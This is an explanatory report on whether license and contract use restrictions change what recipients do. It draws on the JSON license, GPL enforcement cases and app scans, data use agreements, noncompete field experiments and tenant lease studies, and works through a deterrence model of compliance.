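# Do contractual use restrictions change what downstream users do? Evidence from software, data and biotech licensing

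## What use restrictions are and how their effect is measured

A use restriction is a contract or license term that limits what a recipient may do with something. Software developers, database owners, university laboratories, seed companies, drug makers and the developers of many AI models all write such terms. The owner usually wants to share the item but prevent certain uses, such as commercial resale, patenting or experiments on people. Once the owner has handed the item over, the term is effective only if it changes what recipients do, and we cannot tell whether it does from how carefully it is drafted.

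One of the shortest use restrictions dates from 2002, when the programmer Douglas Crockford added a sentence to a standard permissive license, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He put this "JSON license" on several popular programming tools. Fontana (2017), in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*, recounts that Crockford refused many requests to change the wording, though he boasted of having given IBM special permission to use one of the tools for evil. Koch (2010), in *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil*, a message to a mailing list of the volunteer-built operating system Debian, passed on Crockford's final answer to one such complaint: "If you cannot tolerate the license, then do not use the software." The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects,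 had accepted the license for years. According to *JSON License Limitations*, a blog post by the code-auditing company Black Duck, the foundation considered the clause "clearly a joke" but began to worry that lawyers for downstream users might not see it that way. In 2016 Apache barred any new use of the license and gave existing projects several months to move to replacements.

The clause did change what people did. IBM obtained an exemption, and Apache's programmers replaced working code. But neither example involves someone who meant to do harm with the software and held back. Nobody seems to know whether the clause changed what any such person did, and it is hard to say how anyone would find out.

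### The legal instruments

A license is permission from a rights holder to use something, usually on stated conditions. Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use a website or online service. A data use agreement is a signed contract that sets the purposes for which a recipient may use a dataset. KEI (2025), an advocacy group that works on intellectual property, collected the wording of many such agreements. In one, researchers who want data from AMP PD, a public-private program on Parkinson's disease, agree not to file patents on discoveries they make with the data unless the program's committees approve a rare exception.

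A material transfer agreement (MTA) is a contract governing what a laboratory may do with biological material or data it receives. Life scientists have routinely signed MTAs when exchanging materials since the 1980s, according to the National Academies' *Sharing Materials Integral to Published Findings*. For materials described in a published paper, the Academies' committee accepted terms that limit the material to research, bar the use of unapproved material in human subjects and prevent the recipient from sharing it outside the laboratory without permission. The committee objected to terms that give the provider ownership of the recipient's results or limit what the recipient may publish.

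A flow-down clause requires a recipient to impose the same restrictions on anyone they pass the item to. The International HapMap Project, which mapped common patterns of human genetic variation, included one in its August 2003 license. Users could copy the data for any purpose, including commercial ones, but could not file patents that would restrict other people's use of it. They could disclose the data only to people who had confirmed in writing that they were licensees. As a result, researchers could not print individual genotypes in a journal article, because the journal's readers had not given that confirmation.

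### Contract claims and infringement claims

The HapMap lawyers needed that chain of signatures because a contract generally binds only the people who made it. Judge Easterbrook (1996) explained this limit in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database. It sold the database to the public for about $150 under a license that allowed only non-commercial use, and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version and resold the listings over the internet. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but enforced the license as an ordinary contract. Easterbrook wrote that a copyright is "a right against the world", while a contract binds only its parties, so "strangers may do as they please". Someone who found the discs on the street would owe ProCD nothing under the license,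 although copyright would still stop the finder from copying the search program that came with the data.

A licensor with a copyright or patent may therefore prefer to sue for infringement, which can reach people who never agreed to anything. Whether a breach counts as infringement depends on how the term relates to the underlying right. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (Hochberg, 2008), a maker of commercial model-train software had allegedly copied files from a free program and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the license required. The lower court had treated these requirements as covenants, meaning promises whose breach supports only a contract claim. The federal appeals court read them as conditions on the permission itself, largely because the license granted its rights "provided that" users met them. A user who fails a condition has no permission,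 and so infringes. The difference mattered because courts in that region then presumed irreparable harm from likely infringement, which made it easier to win an order stopping the conduct.

Wording alone will not turn every restriction into a condition of this kind. Two years later another appeals court considered a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically, against the game's terms of use. As Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011) explains, the judges required a link between the broken term and one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying or altering the work. The automatic player did neither, so running it breached the contract and infringed nothing. A good many use restrictions look like that one. They forbid a purpose, and a person can pursue a forbidden purpose without making an unauthorized copy. (For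 AI models there is the further difficulty that nobody is sure how far copyright covers the model at all.)

Patent holders face a similar limit after a sale. A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention, but the US Supreme Court held in *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017) that a patent holder loses those rights over an item by selling it. Lexmark had sold discounted printer cartridges to customers who agreed to use them only once, and it could not bring patent claims against the companies that refilled them. The law firm Knobbe Martens concluded that a patent holder who wants to restrict an item after sale must rely on contract, which gives it little power over a third party who never signed.

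### Five responses

Recipients respond to a use restriction in five broad ways, including compliance, compliance in form only, and substitution. Those who comply only in form keep their paperwork in order and carry on as before. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) cites evidence that the Soviet Union did this under the international whaling treaties, falsifying its catch data to appear to be within the quotas. Those who substitute avoid the restriction lawfully by switching to another product or building a replacement, as the Apache projects did. The licensor then has no grounds for complaint, but the activity it hoped to prevent can continue with the replacement.

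Other recipients knowingly ignore the term. Zeidenberg is a clear example, because ProCD's program displayed the license on his screen and would not proceed until he indicated acceptance. Such recipients may weigh the gain against the chance and size of a penalty, as in the deterrence model of compliance.

Some people never notice the use restrictions in their contracts. The best evidence of this comes from noncompete clauses, which bar workers from joining a competitor for some time after leaving a job. *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) reports a field experiment in which many workers seemed unaware of their noncompete until the firm wrote to them after the job had ended. An outside observer can't distinguish a worker who never noticed the clause and had no wish to join a competitor from one who read it and turned down an offer because of it.

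### Compliance rate and effect

A restriction's compliance rate is different from its effect. The compliance rate is the share of users whose conduct meets the restriction, whatever their reason. The effect is the difference between what users did and what they would have done without the restriction.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory releases a dataset to 100 users on condition that they do not use it commercially, and 80 comply. However, 70 would have avoided commercial use anyway, because they are students or academics with nothing to sell. The compliance rate is 80 percent, but the effect is 80 − 70 = 10 percentage points. If the term did not cause anyone to use the data commercially, it stopped 10 of the 30 users who would otherwise have done so. If only 40 users obeyed a more demanding term, and 5 would have behaved that way without it, compliance would be half as high but the effect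 would be larger, at 35 percentage points.

A rule's compliance rate can be a poor measure of its effect on behavior. Raustiala notes that for most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect and behavior hardly changed. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their output, and with it their pollution, had fallen. By contrast, most drivers exceed speed limits but still drive more slowly than they probably would without them.

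A high compliance rate may be a sign that a rule requires little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears about the same number of wrong notes in each and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. She overlooks that the orchestras with less practice may have chosen easier pieces. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties they can keep, so Downs and colleagues propose judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

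Treaties are only loosely analogous to licenses, because governments negotiate treaties while most licensees are offered a standard form. Licensees can still decline, however. ProCD's buyers could return the discs for a refund if they disliked the terms, and Crockford told his critics to stay away. The people who accept a license, and whose compliance can be counted, are therefore disproportionately those who already had no objection to the restriction.

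### Ways of measuring

Compliant users are hard to count, and estimating a restriction's effect also requires evidence of what users would have done without it. The available methods differ a good deal in how much of this evidence they can provide.

Self-reports can provide evidence of conduct and motives that researchers cannot observe directly. Researchers can ask people whether they read a term, whether they gave up a plan because of it and what they think would happen if they broke it. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used survey data on 11,500 American workers and found that those with noncompetes changed jobs less, and that their moves were more often to employers that did not compete with their old one. The pattern held even in states that do not enforce the clauses, which suggests that contract language can influence people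 even when courts will not enforce it. But this is only an association. Employers do not assign noncompetes at random, so earlier research could not identify what the clauses themselves cause, according to the Upjohn Institute's *The Effects of Noncompetes on Workers and Employers*. Respondents also have reason not to report their own breaches. General impressions of success are even weaker evidence. KEI quotes an account in which many HapMap participants thought the license had met its aim, but their opinion does not show how many patents people would have filed without it.

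Inspections rely on what an inspector finds on site instead of what the user reports. They can give a fair compliance rate for the places visited if the inspector checks more than the user's own records, which were unreliable in the Soviet whaling case. But an inspection only records compliance at the time of the visit and doesn't show what caused it. An inspector in a former Soviet republic in the 1990s would have found the pollution limits met and might have wrongly credited the treaty.

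Automated scans are cheap and can check far more code. Auditing software can search a company's code for license texts and known components. Black Duck reports finding JSON-licensed code this way, although the license is not among the most common it sees. Scans suit restrictions whose breach is visible in the code itself, such as the missing names and notices in the model-train case. They can establish that a company has Crockford's code, but not whether the company uses it for good or evil. More generally, they cannot detect the purpose for which someone runs a program.

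Court records are more detailed because both sides have to produce evidence, and they show that at least one licensor enforced its terms. But they are a poor sample of what users do, because they leave out users who comply without being sued and users whose breaches go unnoticed. EIG's *Noncompete Clauses* (2023), a guide for policymakers, quotes a 1960 law review article's claim that for each noncompete that reaches a court, thousands more restrain employees and rival firms without a lawsuit, including some that no judge would uphold. Zeidenberg breached publicly, by selling listings on the open web for less than ProCD charged its commercial customers. A shopkeeper who bought the $150 discs and used them to mail flyers to the neighborhood would have broken the same term, but ProCD would probably never have found out.

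Natural experiments, in which a rule changes in one place while most other things stay the same, come closest to measuring the effect of a restriction. Raustiala reports that when Montana temporarily replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months. This suggests that the old limit had restrained a small group of drivers and made little difference to the rest. The comparison is imperfect, however, because most of the fast drivers came from other states, and the lack of a limit may have attracted some of them.

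A randomized experiment removes that doubt by assigning the restriction at random. Cowgill and colleagues did this with about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters at two finance firms, varying the pay and whether the contract contained a noncompete, how prominent it was and how long it lasted. They found that removing the noncompete increased moves between competing employers by 36 to 52 percent, so the restriction had a large effect on conduct even though many of the workers had not noticed it at first. It is less clear that the noncompete served its usual purpose of protecting secrets. All the contracts also contained a confidentiality clause, and the researchers found no evidence that dropping the noncompete led to more leaks. Few licensors could run such an experiment, because the two firms had to offer different terms to similar people and then see where they went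 to work. The publisher of a dataset or program that anyone can download usually cannot see what users do with it.

Hidden breaches lead to an undercount of violations and, worse, can make a restriction appear to work when it doesn't. In the earlier example, 30 of the dataset's 100 users would use it commercially without a restriction. If the laboratory adds its restriction, all 30 might continue, but 10 of them might stop mentioning the dataset in public. An observer relying on public evidence would then see apparent compliance rise from 70 to 80 percent and report an effect of 10 percentage points, even though commercial use had not changed.

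## Why people obey or ignore contract terms

A user who thinks nobody will notice a breach has one less reason to comply. The deterrence model, which economists apply to crime as well as to contracts, expresses this as a formula. It describes a self-interested user who weighs the gain from a breach against its expected cost, and who complies when

g < p(L + V) + m

In this formula, g is the gain from the breach and p is the chance that the licensor catches the user and acts. L is the legal loss if that happens, including damages and lawyers' fees. V is the value of any access the user would then lose, such as updates, future supply or an online account. The last term, m, is the moral and reputational cost. It is outside the brackets because a person who dislikes breaking promises bears the moral cost even if nobody finds out, although reputational damage usually does depend on somebody finding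 out.

Suppose a company could make $50,000 by using a research-only dataset in a commercial product. A lawsuit would cost it $500,000, losing access to the provider's later datasets would cost another $200,000, and nobody at the company has moral qualms, so m = 0. If the chance of being caught and sued is 1 percent, the expected loss is 0.01 × $700,000 = $7,000, so the company expects to profit from the breach. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $70,000, which exceeds the gain. The break-even chance is about 7 percent. If the chance stayed at 1 percent, the combined penalty would have to exceed $5 million to deter the company.

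Now suppose the provider has no later datasets to withhold, so V is zero. Even a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit then produces an expected loss of only $50,000, which equals the gain. A licensor that keeps supplying something the user needs can therefore deter breaches that a lawsuit alone would not. Detection also does little to deter breaches unless the provider acts on it. A provider that discovers half of all breaches but pursues only one in 50 of those leaves p at 1 percent.

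All of these quantities are the user's own estimates, and the user may not even know that the restriction exists. Cowgill and colleagues allow for this in the model behind their noncompete experiment, where the worker multiplies the perceived chance that the contract contains a noncompete, the perceived chance that the firm will enforce it, and the loss from having to turn down a later job. If the company in the example saw a 50% chance that the dataset's license forbade commercial use, it would halve the $70,000 to $35,000 and go ahead. A company that never considered the license would count no expected loss.

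### How many people read the terms

Very few software buyers look at the license before they buy. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the web browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it. Because the agreements were easy to reach, the researchers concluded that the effort of reading and understanding them deterred shoppers.

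The study tested the argument that a few careful buyers protect everyone else because sellers must offer fair terms to compete for them. One or two readers in 1,000 are probably too few for that, and they are also too few for a use restriction to influence many people at the time of purchase. Browsing records miss anyone who read the agreement later, during installation or when a question came up, so the share of buyers who ever read it may be higher.

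To study reading more directly, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network they had invented. About 74 percent took a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. The abstract of their study, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, reports that those who opened the documents spent an average of 73 seconds on the privacy policy and 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would have taken 30 and 16 minutes to read at a normal adult speed. Under one clause in the terms, quoted by Sovern on a consumer law blog, users assigned their first-born child to the company. Fortune (2016) reported that 98 percent of participants missed the planted clauses.

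The freelance recruiters in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment had more at stake than students joining an unfamiliar network for a class. They were offered a contract for paid work, and they deal with employment contracts for a living. The researchers timed how long they spent on each page. When the noncompete was in its usual place on page seven, half of the recruiters who opened the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page, and a third of them skipped it. Among recruiters who spent at least five seconds on page seven, those who found a noncompete there were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign than those who didn't.

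A licensor can make people read a term by displaying it prominently, but fewer may then sign. In another version of the contract, the researchers announced the noncompete in the first email, moved it to page one and required a separate signature. Everyone spent at least six seconds on that page. However, recruiters offered this version were 15 percent less likely to take the job than those offered no noncompete, about the same effect as cutting the pay by $12 an hour. Those who accepted it were later more willing to work for a competitor than recruiters who had signed the version with the clause on page seven. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people still willing to sign were disproportionately those who did not expect the firm to enforce the clause. A prominent use restriction could likewise drive away cautious users and leave the licensor with less cautious ones.

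Some people consult a contract only after something goes wrong. Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, cites her own survey of Massachusetts tenants, in which 51 percent of those who had a problem with their rental said it led them to look at the lease. A term that almost nobody read at the start can therefore still affect a later decision, even if it is unenforceable.

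### Obeying terms that no court would enforce

*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), an earlier draft of the national survey research on noncompetes, gives more detail on why workers stay in their jobs even where the clauses are unenforceable. Workers with noncompetes turned down about 40 percent of the offers they received from competitors at least partly because of the clause. Those who believed that their employer would sue and that a court would side with it were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of the clause. State law did not predict whether workers saw the clause as a barrier to moving.

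Employers' reminders seemed to matter more than workers' beliefs. Workers whose employer had reminded them of their noncompete were 39 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of the agreement. Once Starr and colleagues accounted for reminders, the association between workers' beliefs and turning down offers shrank sharply. But the employers that send reminders may also be the ones most willing to sue, and their workers may know it. Of those who had ever signed a noncompete, 67 percent said it had never affected a decision to move, though many of them may never have had an offer from a competitor.

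Workers' beliefs about whether noncompetes are enforceable vary little with the law. Prescott and Starr's *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024) found that employees tended to believe noncompetes, including their own, were enforceable even when they clearly were not. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, about 75 percent of employees in states that enforce noncompetes believed the clauses were enforceable, as did about 70 percent in states that do not enforce them. Prescott and Starr conclude that this mistake probably causes workers to pass up better jobs.

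Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) found in *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* that noncompetes cover about 18 percent of the US labor force and are common even in states that do not enforce them. Only about 10 percent of employees negotiate over them. Furth-Matzkin points out that courts typically strike out only the term they reject, so a drafter risks little by including an unenforceable one. A licensor has the same incentive to include a restriction of doubtful validity.

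The recruiter experiment is causal evidence that people obey a term even when no one will enforce it. The firm that hired the recruiters had agreed with the researchers never to enforce the noncompete. A competing firm then offered the same recruiters work, and about four weeks later the first firm reminded them of their obligations under its contract. Before the reminder, Cowgill and colleagues detected no effect of the noncompete on who worked for the competitor, even among recruiters who signed the prominent version. Afterward, 39 percent of the first firm's recruiters without a noncompete had an open contract with the competitor. Signing the prominent clause lowered that share by an estimated 12 percentage points, and signing the one on page seven lowered it by an estimated 20.

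The competitor had also varied its pay at random, so the researchers could express the clause's deterrent effect in dollars. After the reminder, the page-seven clause discouraged recruiters about as much as a pay cut of $50 an hour, more than the competitor's average offer. In the deterrence model, this roughly measures the cost that recruiters attached to a breach, although the legal part of that cost was in fact zero.

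The reason the reminder worked is less clear. Some recruiters learned from it about a clause they had never noticed, and all of them may have taken it as a sign that the firm was paying attention, which would raise their estimate of p. Recruiters who had signed the prominent version almost certainly knew about the clause already, so for them the sign of attention probably mattered. The researchers had asked a panel of experts to predict the results, and the panel expected the prominent clause to deter people before any reminder.

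The effect was about the same whether or not the recruiter's home state enforced noncompetes. This fits the survey evidence, but every contract named Florida law and Florida courts, so a recruiter living in a state that does not enforce noncompetes could reasonably have worried that home-state law would not apply.

Furth-Matzkin studied a different kind of unenforceable term in three online experiments with Massachusetts residents. Participants read and signed a lease, then imagined that the landlord had ignored their complaint about a leaking roof until rain ruined their television. Massachusetts law makes the landlord liable for such damage, even if the lease says otherwise. One version of the lease acknowledged this liability, another did not mention it, and a third disclaimed it.

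| Participants' response | Lease acknowledged liability | Lease silent | Lease disclaimed liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would bear the cost themselves (first experiment, 397 people) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Believed the landlord had to pay (second experiment, 105 people) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Would bear the cost themselves, without legal information (third experiment, 405 people) | 3% | 13% | 22% |
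| Would bear the cost themselves, after legal information (third experiment) | 2% | 3% | 5% |

Furth-Matzkin emphasizes the contrast between 2 and 23 percent in the first experiment, but much of that gap comes from the reassuring effect of a lease that told tenants their rights. The effect of adding an unenforceable term is the difference between the lease with the disclaimer and the silent lease, which was 7 percentage points in the first experiment and 9 in the third. Her statistical tests for these results compare all three leases at once, so they do not establish this smaller difference by themselves, although its appearance in both experiments gives some reassurance.

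The disclaimer had a much larger effect on beliefs, and it discouraged people from checking them. In the second experiment, participants could earn a $2 bonus for correctly stating whether the landlord had to pay, and they could search the web for the answer. Ninety-one percent of those with the silent lease searched, compared with 57 percent of those with the disclaimer. Among those who searched after reading the disclaimer, only 52 percent got the answer right.

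Among participants in the third experiment who read the disclaimer, being told that landlords cannot disclaim this liability cut the share who would pay for the damage from 22 to 5 percent and raised the share who thought they would probably win in court from 25 to 74 percent. All these answers concern an imaginary television, and a tenant with a real one might search for longer or be more afraid of upsetting the landlord. Still, the pattern suggests that the disclaimer worked mainly by misinforming people, since it lost most of its effect once they knew the law.

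### From employees and tenants to licensees

Employees and tenants differ from many licensees in ways that affect almost every part of the deterrence model. Cowgill and colleagues suggest their model may apply to other employment terms, such as confidentiality agreements and agreements to repay training costs. Applying it to people who download a program or dataset requires further assumptions.

Employers know who their workers are and can often find out where they go next. In the experiment, the competing firm told recruiters that it had seen their related experience, and many of them had listed the first job on their online profiles. Landlords know where to find their tenants. Farmers who buy engineered seed can also be identified because they sign for it, and researchers can ask them whether they know the planting rules. But the publisher of a free download may not know who has taken a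 copy, which keeps p low and leaves the publisher unable to send a reminder. An anonymous downloader who clicked past the license is therefore most like a recruiter before the reminder, when the noncompete had no detectable effect. If anything, the recruiter had more reason to comply, having signed a contract with a firm that knew who had signed it.

With p close to zero, compliance depends almost entirely on m, the moral and reputational penalty. The recruiter experiment offers a little evidence about conduct that the first firm would have struggled to detect. Recruiters could easily have completed the competitor's task by passing on confidential résumés from the first firm, but only about 4 percent of those who had worked for it did so. The panel of experts had predicted much more sharing. The confidentiality clause in every contract may explain this restraint, but so could professional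 habit or the fear of being found out, since these recruiters were not anonymous.

Workers and tenants tend to assume that everything in a contract is binding. An individual programmer might well assume the same about a license, but only after seeing it. AI developers sometimes drop the license label when they republish a modified model, so the next person to download it may not see the license.

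A large company's lawyers are more likely than an individual programmer to read the license and to know which terms a court would doubt, so an invalid restriction is less likely to mislead the company. In Furth-Matzkin's third experiment, a short explanation of the law removed most of the effect on tenants, and a legal department can explain the law in more detail. But a large company is also easy to identify and has assets worth suing for, and it may want to keep buying from the licensor, which makes V larger. It therefore has good reason to obey restrictions that it thinks a court would uphold, and perhaps some doubtful ones too if a dispute would cost more than the forbidden use is worth.

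Under the model, license terms are least likely to influence people who intend a serious crime. Someone who plans to use a program for fraud already risks prison, so the chance of a civil suit for breaking the license adds little deterrence. Such a person is also unlikely to put much weight on a promise made by clicking a button.

Licensors can make some downloaders more like employees by requiring registration with a verified name and work address. They can then send reminders and refuse the next release to anyone who breaks the terms. Registration would presumably also deter some people, as the prominent noncompete did. Those deterred could include cautious users as well as people who planned to break the terms and did not want to give their names.

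## Open-source software licenses and licenses that bar competitors

Most open-source developers do not know who downloads their code, but they have two advantages that a dataset publisher may lack. Anyone can buy and inspect a router, television or phone app that contains their code. The developers also own the copyright, so they can sue a company that never signed an agreement. Their experience gives some idea of how well license terms work when a breach leaves evidence and the law favors the licensor.

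### What the GPL requires

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known open-source license that imposes real obligations. The Free Software Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for users' freedom to change their software, published version 2 in 1991, and that version still covers the core of the Linux operating system. The GPL is a copyleft license, so anyone who distributes a modified version of the software must use the same license and offer the source code, which is the text that programmers write and edit. Devices run an executable version of that text, which people cannot easily read or change.

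The GPL leaves use free. A company may run a GPL program for any purpose, including one its authors detest, and may alter it privately without telling anyone. Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), a ruling in a dispute over television software, quotes the sentence in version 2 that puts everything except copying, distribution and modification outside the license's scope. A bank that rewrites part of Linux for its own servers therefore owes nobody a copy. The main duties begin when a company passes the program on:

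1. It must keep the copyright notices and include the text of the license.
2. It must mark the files it has changed.
3. It must license any work based on the program under the GPL as a whole, and may not add restrictions of its own.
4. If it distributes an executable version, it must include the complete source code or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply that code to anyone who asks. The code must include the scripts that control compilation and installation.
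5. If it breaks these terms, it loses its permission to copy and distribute the program, and the copyright holders can sue for infringement.

Among the GPL's variants, the Lesser GPL (LGPL) has milder terms meant for shared libraries, and the Affero GPL (AGPL) extends the source-code duty to companies that let people use a modified version over a network. Version 3 of the GPL, released in 2007, gives first-time violators 30 days after a notice to fix the violation.

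The GPL places a condition on redistribution, so its record is evidence of whether companies meet a fairly easy obligation that outsiders can check. It is not direct evidence of whether people obey a term that forbids use for a particular purpose.

### What scans of software find

The largest check of this kind is by Duan, Bijlani and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Open-Source License Violation and 1-day Security Risk at Large Scale*. Their tool, OSSPolice, extracts distinctive features, such as text strings and function names, from an app's executable files and looks for them in a database of open-source code. They ran it on 1.6 million free Android apps collected from Google's app store in December 2016. About 40,000 apps appeared to contain C or C++ code under the GPL or AGPL, and about 2,000 appeared to contain Java code under those licenses. A second program searched each app's store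 description and the developer's website for matching source code, and cleared only 55 apps.

Compliance may be higher than the rate of well below 1 percent that these figures imply, because some of the flagged apps may have had permission to keep their code private. Most of them (34,055) contained the PDF viewer MuPDF. Its owner sells commercial licenses to companies that don't want to publish their code, including Dropbox and HP. It also licenses MuPDF to Adobe, whose own licensees may then use it without publishing their code. When Duan and colleagues sent MuPDF's developers the list of flagged apps, the developers replied that even they could not easily tell who was entitled to use it. They returned a shorter list of app developers who used the software without being customers, so at least some of the suspected violations look real.

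The tool also makes mistakes. In a test on apps whose contents the researchers knew, 82 percent of its C and C++ matches were correct. The researchers required closer matches before flagging a license problem, which should have removed many of the errors. The second program could also have missed source code that a developer offered inside the app or on an obscure web page. The 40,000 are therefore possible violations, and nobody knows how many a court would confirm.

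The researchers also asked 10 randomly chosen developers of flagged apps for their source code, and none supplied it. One had advertised its app as GPL software in the app store but refused to release the code, and instead directed the researchers to a different app that it called "99%" similar. The sample is small, and some of the developers may have held commercial licenses, but a refused request is still better evidence of a breach than a match in a database.

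The study also suggests why the expected penalty was low. The developers of FFmpeg, a widely used video program that the scan found in thousands of apps, were interested in the list but said they lacked the resources to enforce their license, so p in the deterrence model was close to zero. Developers also stood to gain from breach, because most of the PDF libraries that the researchers found were either under the GPL or AGPL or for sale, which left few free alternatives for a developer who wanted to keep the code private.

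Other scans also find poor compliance, even with terms that are easy to meet. Linux Magazine's *OpenLogic Research Finds Mobile Apps Fail to Comply with OSS Licenses* reported on a 2011 scan of 635 popular phone apps by OpenLogic, a company that sold compliance services. The scan identified 52 apps with code under the permissive Apache license and 16 with GPL or LGPL code. Only 29 percent of these, about 20 apps, met the license terms. The Apache license mostly requires a distributor to include the license text and keep certain notices. A company that fails to do that probably never checked the terms, rather than deciding not to comply.

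Programmers who copy small pieces of code from a website seem to pay even less attention to the license. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, studied Java code copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Stack Overflow's license requires users to credit the source and to release adapted code under a compatible license. They estimated that at most a quarter of the copied snippets carried the required credit, and that at most 1.8 percent of the projects containing such code used it in a way the license allowed. Almost half of the developers they surveyed admitted copying without credit, and about two-thirds did not know the license or what it required. These are again possible violations, because copyright may not protect a short or obvious snippet,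 and whoever posted an answer may have copied it from elsewhere.

Companies have much better tools now, but the scans do not show that the problem has gone away. Black Duck reported in 2025 that 56 percent of the 965 commercial codebases it had examined contained license conflicts, meaning components whose terms appeared to clash with each other or with the license of the whole product. Its customers often commission an audit before a merger, so they are not a random sample, and a conflict in a company's internal code becomes a GPL violation only if the company distributes the code. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of the research on license management, blames continuing trouble on poor understanding and poor implementation of license terms. (A 2026 scan by Jewitt, Li and colleagues, in *Don't Trust the Label*, found that restrictive license labels rarely survive the passage from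 AI training data to finished applications.)

None of these scans can measure the effect of the GPL. Some of the developers who published their apps' code would have done so under any license. And companies that wrote their own code to avoid the GPL don't appear among its users, even though the license changed what they did.

### What companies do when someone complains

Individual disputes are better evidence of a license's effect, because we can compare a company's conduct before and after the complaint. In 2003 programmers noticed that a popular home wireless router from Linksys, which Cisco was then buying, ran Linux, although Linksys had not released the source code. They complained publicly, and Linksys published the code within months. Volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers that was later adapted to hundreds of other models. Linux's license had a large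 effect without a lawsuit, and most of the benefit went to people who had no part in the dispute.

About two years later, Linksys switched the standard model to a proprietary operating system that needed less memory, and sold the Linux version separately to enthusiasts. Cheaper hardware was probably the main reason, but the switch also meant Linksys no longer had to publish Linux code for the standard router. The earlier correction did not make the whole company compliant. The Free Software Foundation sued Cisco in 2008 over a series of other Linksys products, and the settlement required Cisco to appoint someone to supervise compliance.

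Harald Welte, a German programmer who wrote part of Linux's firewall code, was the first to show that a court would enforce the GPL. In 2004 a Munich court barred Sitecom, a maker of network equipment, from distributing his code in a router unless it complied with the license. The next year the security company Fortinet settled after a similar order and agreed to provide source code. D-Link promised to stop its breach but refused to pay Welte's costs, arguing that the GPL was not binding, and a Frankfurt court ruled against it in 2006. Welte's project reported that it had by then resolved 100 cases, all in its favor. However, Welte chose which companies to pursue and presumably preferred clear violations.

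In the United States, most of the early suits concerned BusyBox, a compact set of basic tools found in many small Linux devices. The first defendant, Monsoon Multimedia, settled within weeks in 2007. It agreed to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, notify its customers of their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. Others settled on similar terms. In 2009 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, joined a BusyBox developer in suing 14 companies, including Best Buy and Samsung. After one of them, Westinghouse Digital, stopped defending itself, the court awarded $90,000 in damages plus legal costs and ordered the company to hand over its remaining infringing televisions.

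The defendants complied, and enforcement persuaded some companies to publish code, but it is harder to say what else the suits achieved. Rob Landley, a former BusyBox maintainer who had helped start the litigation, later said he regretted it. After a dozen suits, he knew of no line of code that had been added to BusyBox as a result. Enforcement also gave some companies a reason to stop using the program. In 2012 a Sony engineer proposed a replacement under a permissive license, partly because a company that broke the BusyBox license could have to answer for all the other GPL code in its product. Landley had himself begun such a replacement, Toybox, which Google later built into Android.

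Copyright holders can also lose, or win too late for it to matter much. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued the software company VMware in Germany in 2015 for combining Linux code with a proprietary product. The courts dismissed the case because he had not shown which of his own contributions VMware had used. VMware planned to remove the disputed component anyway. In France, the small software company Entr'Ouvert sued the telecommunications group Orange in 2011 over a GPL login library that Orange had used in a government web portal. The case lasted almost 13 years, and few small licensors could keep a lawsuit going that long. French courts first held that Entr'Ouvert could sue only for breach of contract, but France's highest civil court reversed that in 2022. In 2024 the Paris appeal court found infringement and awarded €500,000 for lost earnings and €150,000 for moral harm, among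 other sums.

### Vizio and the buyer's claim

The Conservancy is suing the television maker Vizio as a customer, which could increase the number of people able to enforce the GPL. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* (2026) describes the history, mostly from the Conservancy's complaint. A Conservancy employee bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found no source code with it. Vizio then supplied six supposedly complete versions of the code over about a year, and the Conservancy answered each with a detailed report of what was missing. According to the complaint, none of the six would fully compile into a working program. Vizio stopped replying in early 2020. The Conservancy bought three more models in 2021, found no source code with those either, and sued.

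If the complaint is accurate, Vizio's submissions seem to have complied in form only, although the company may have had trouble getting the code from its chip supplier, which joined a call about the problem. Vizio also had an advertising and data business to protect. According to the complaint, that business earned nearly $300 million in gross profit in 2022, compared with $15 million from hardware. Access to the code could in principle help programmers change how a TV collects viewing data.

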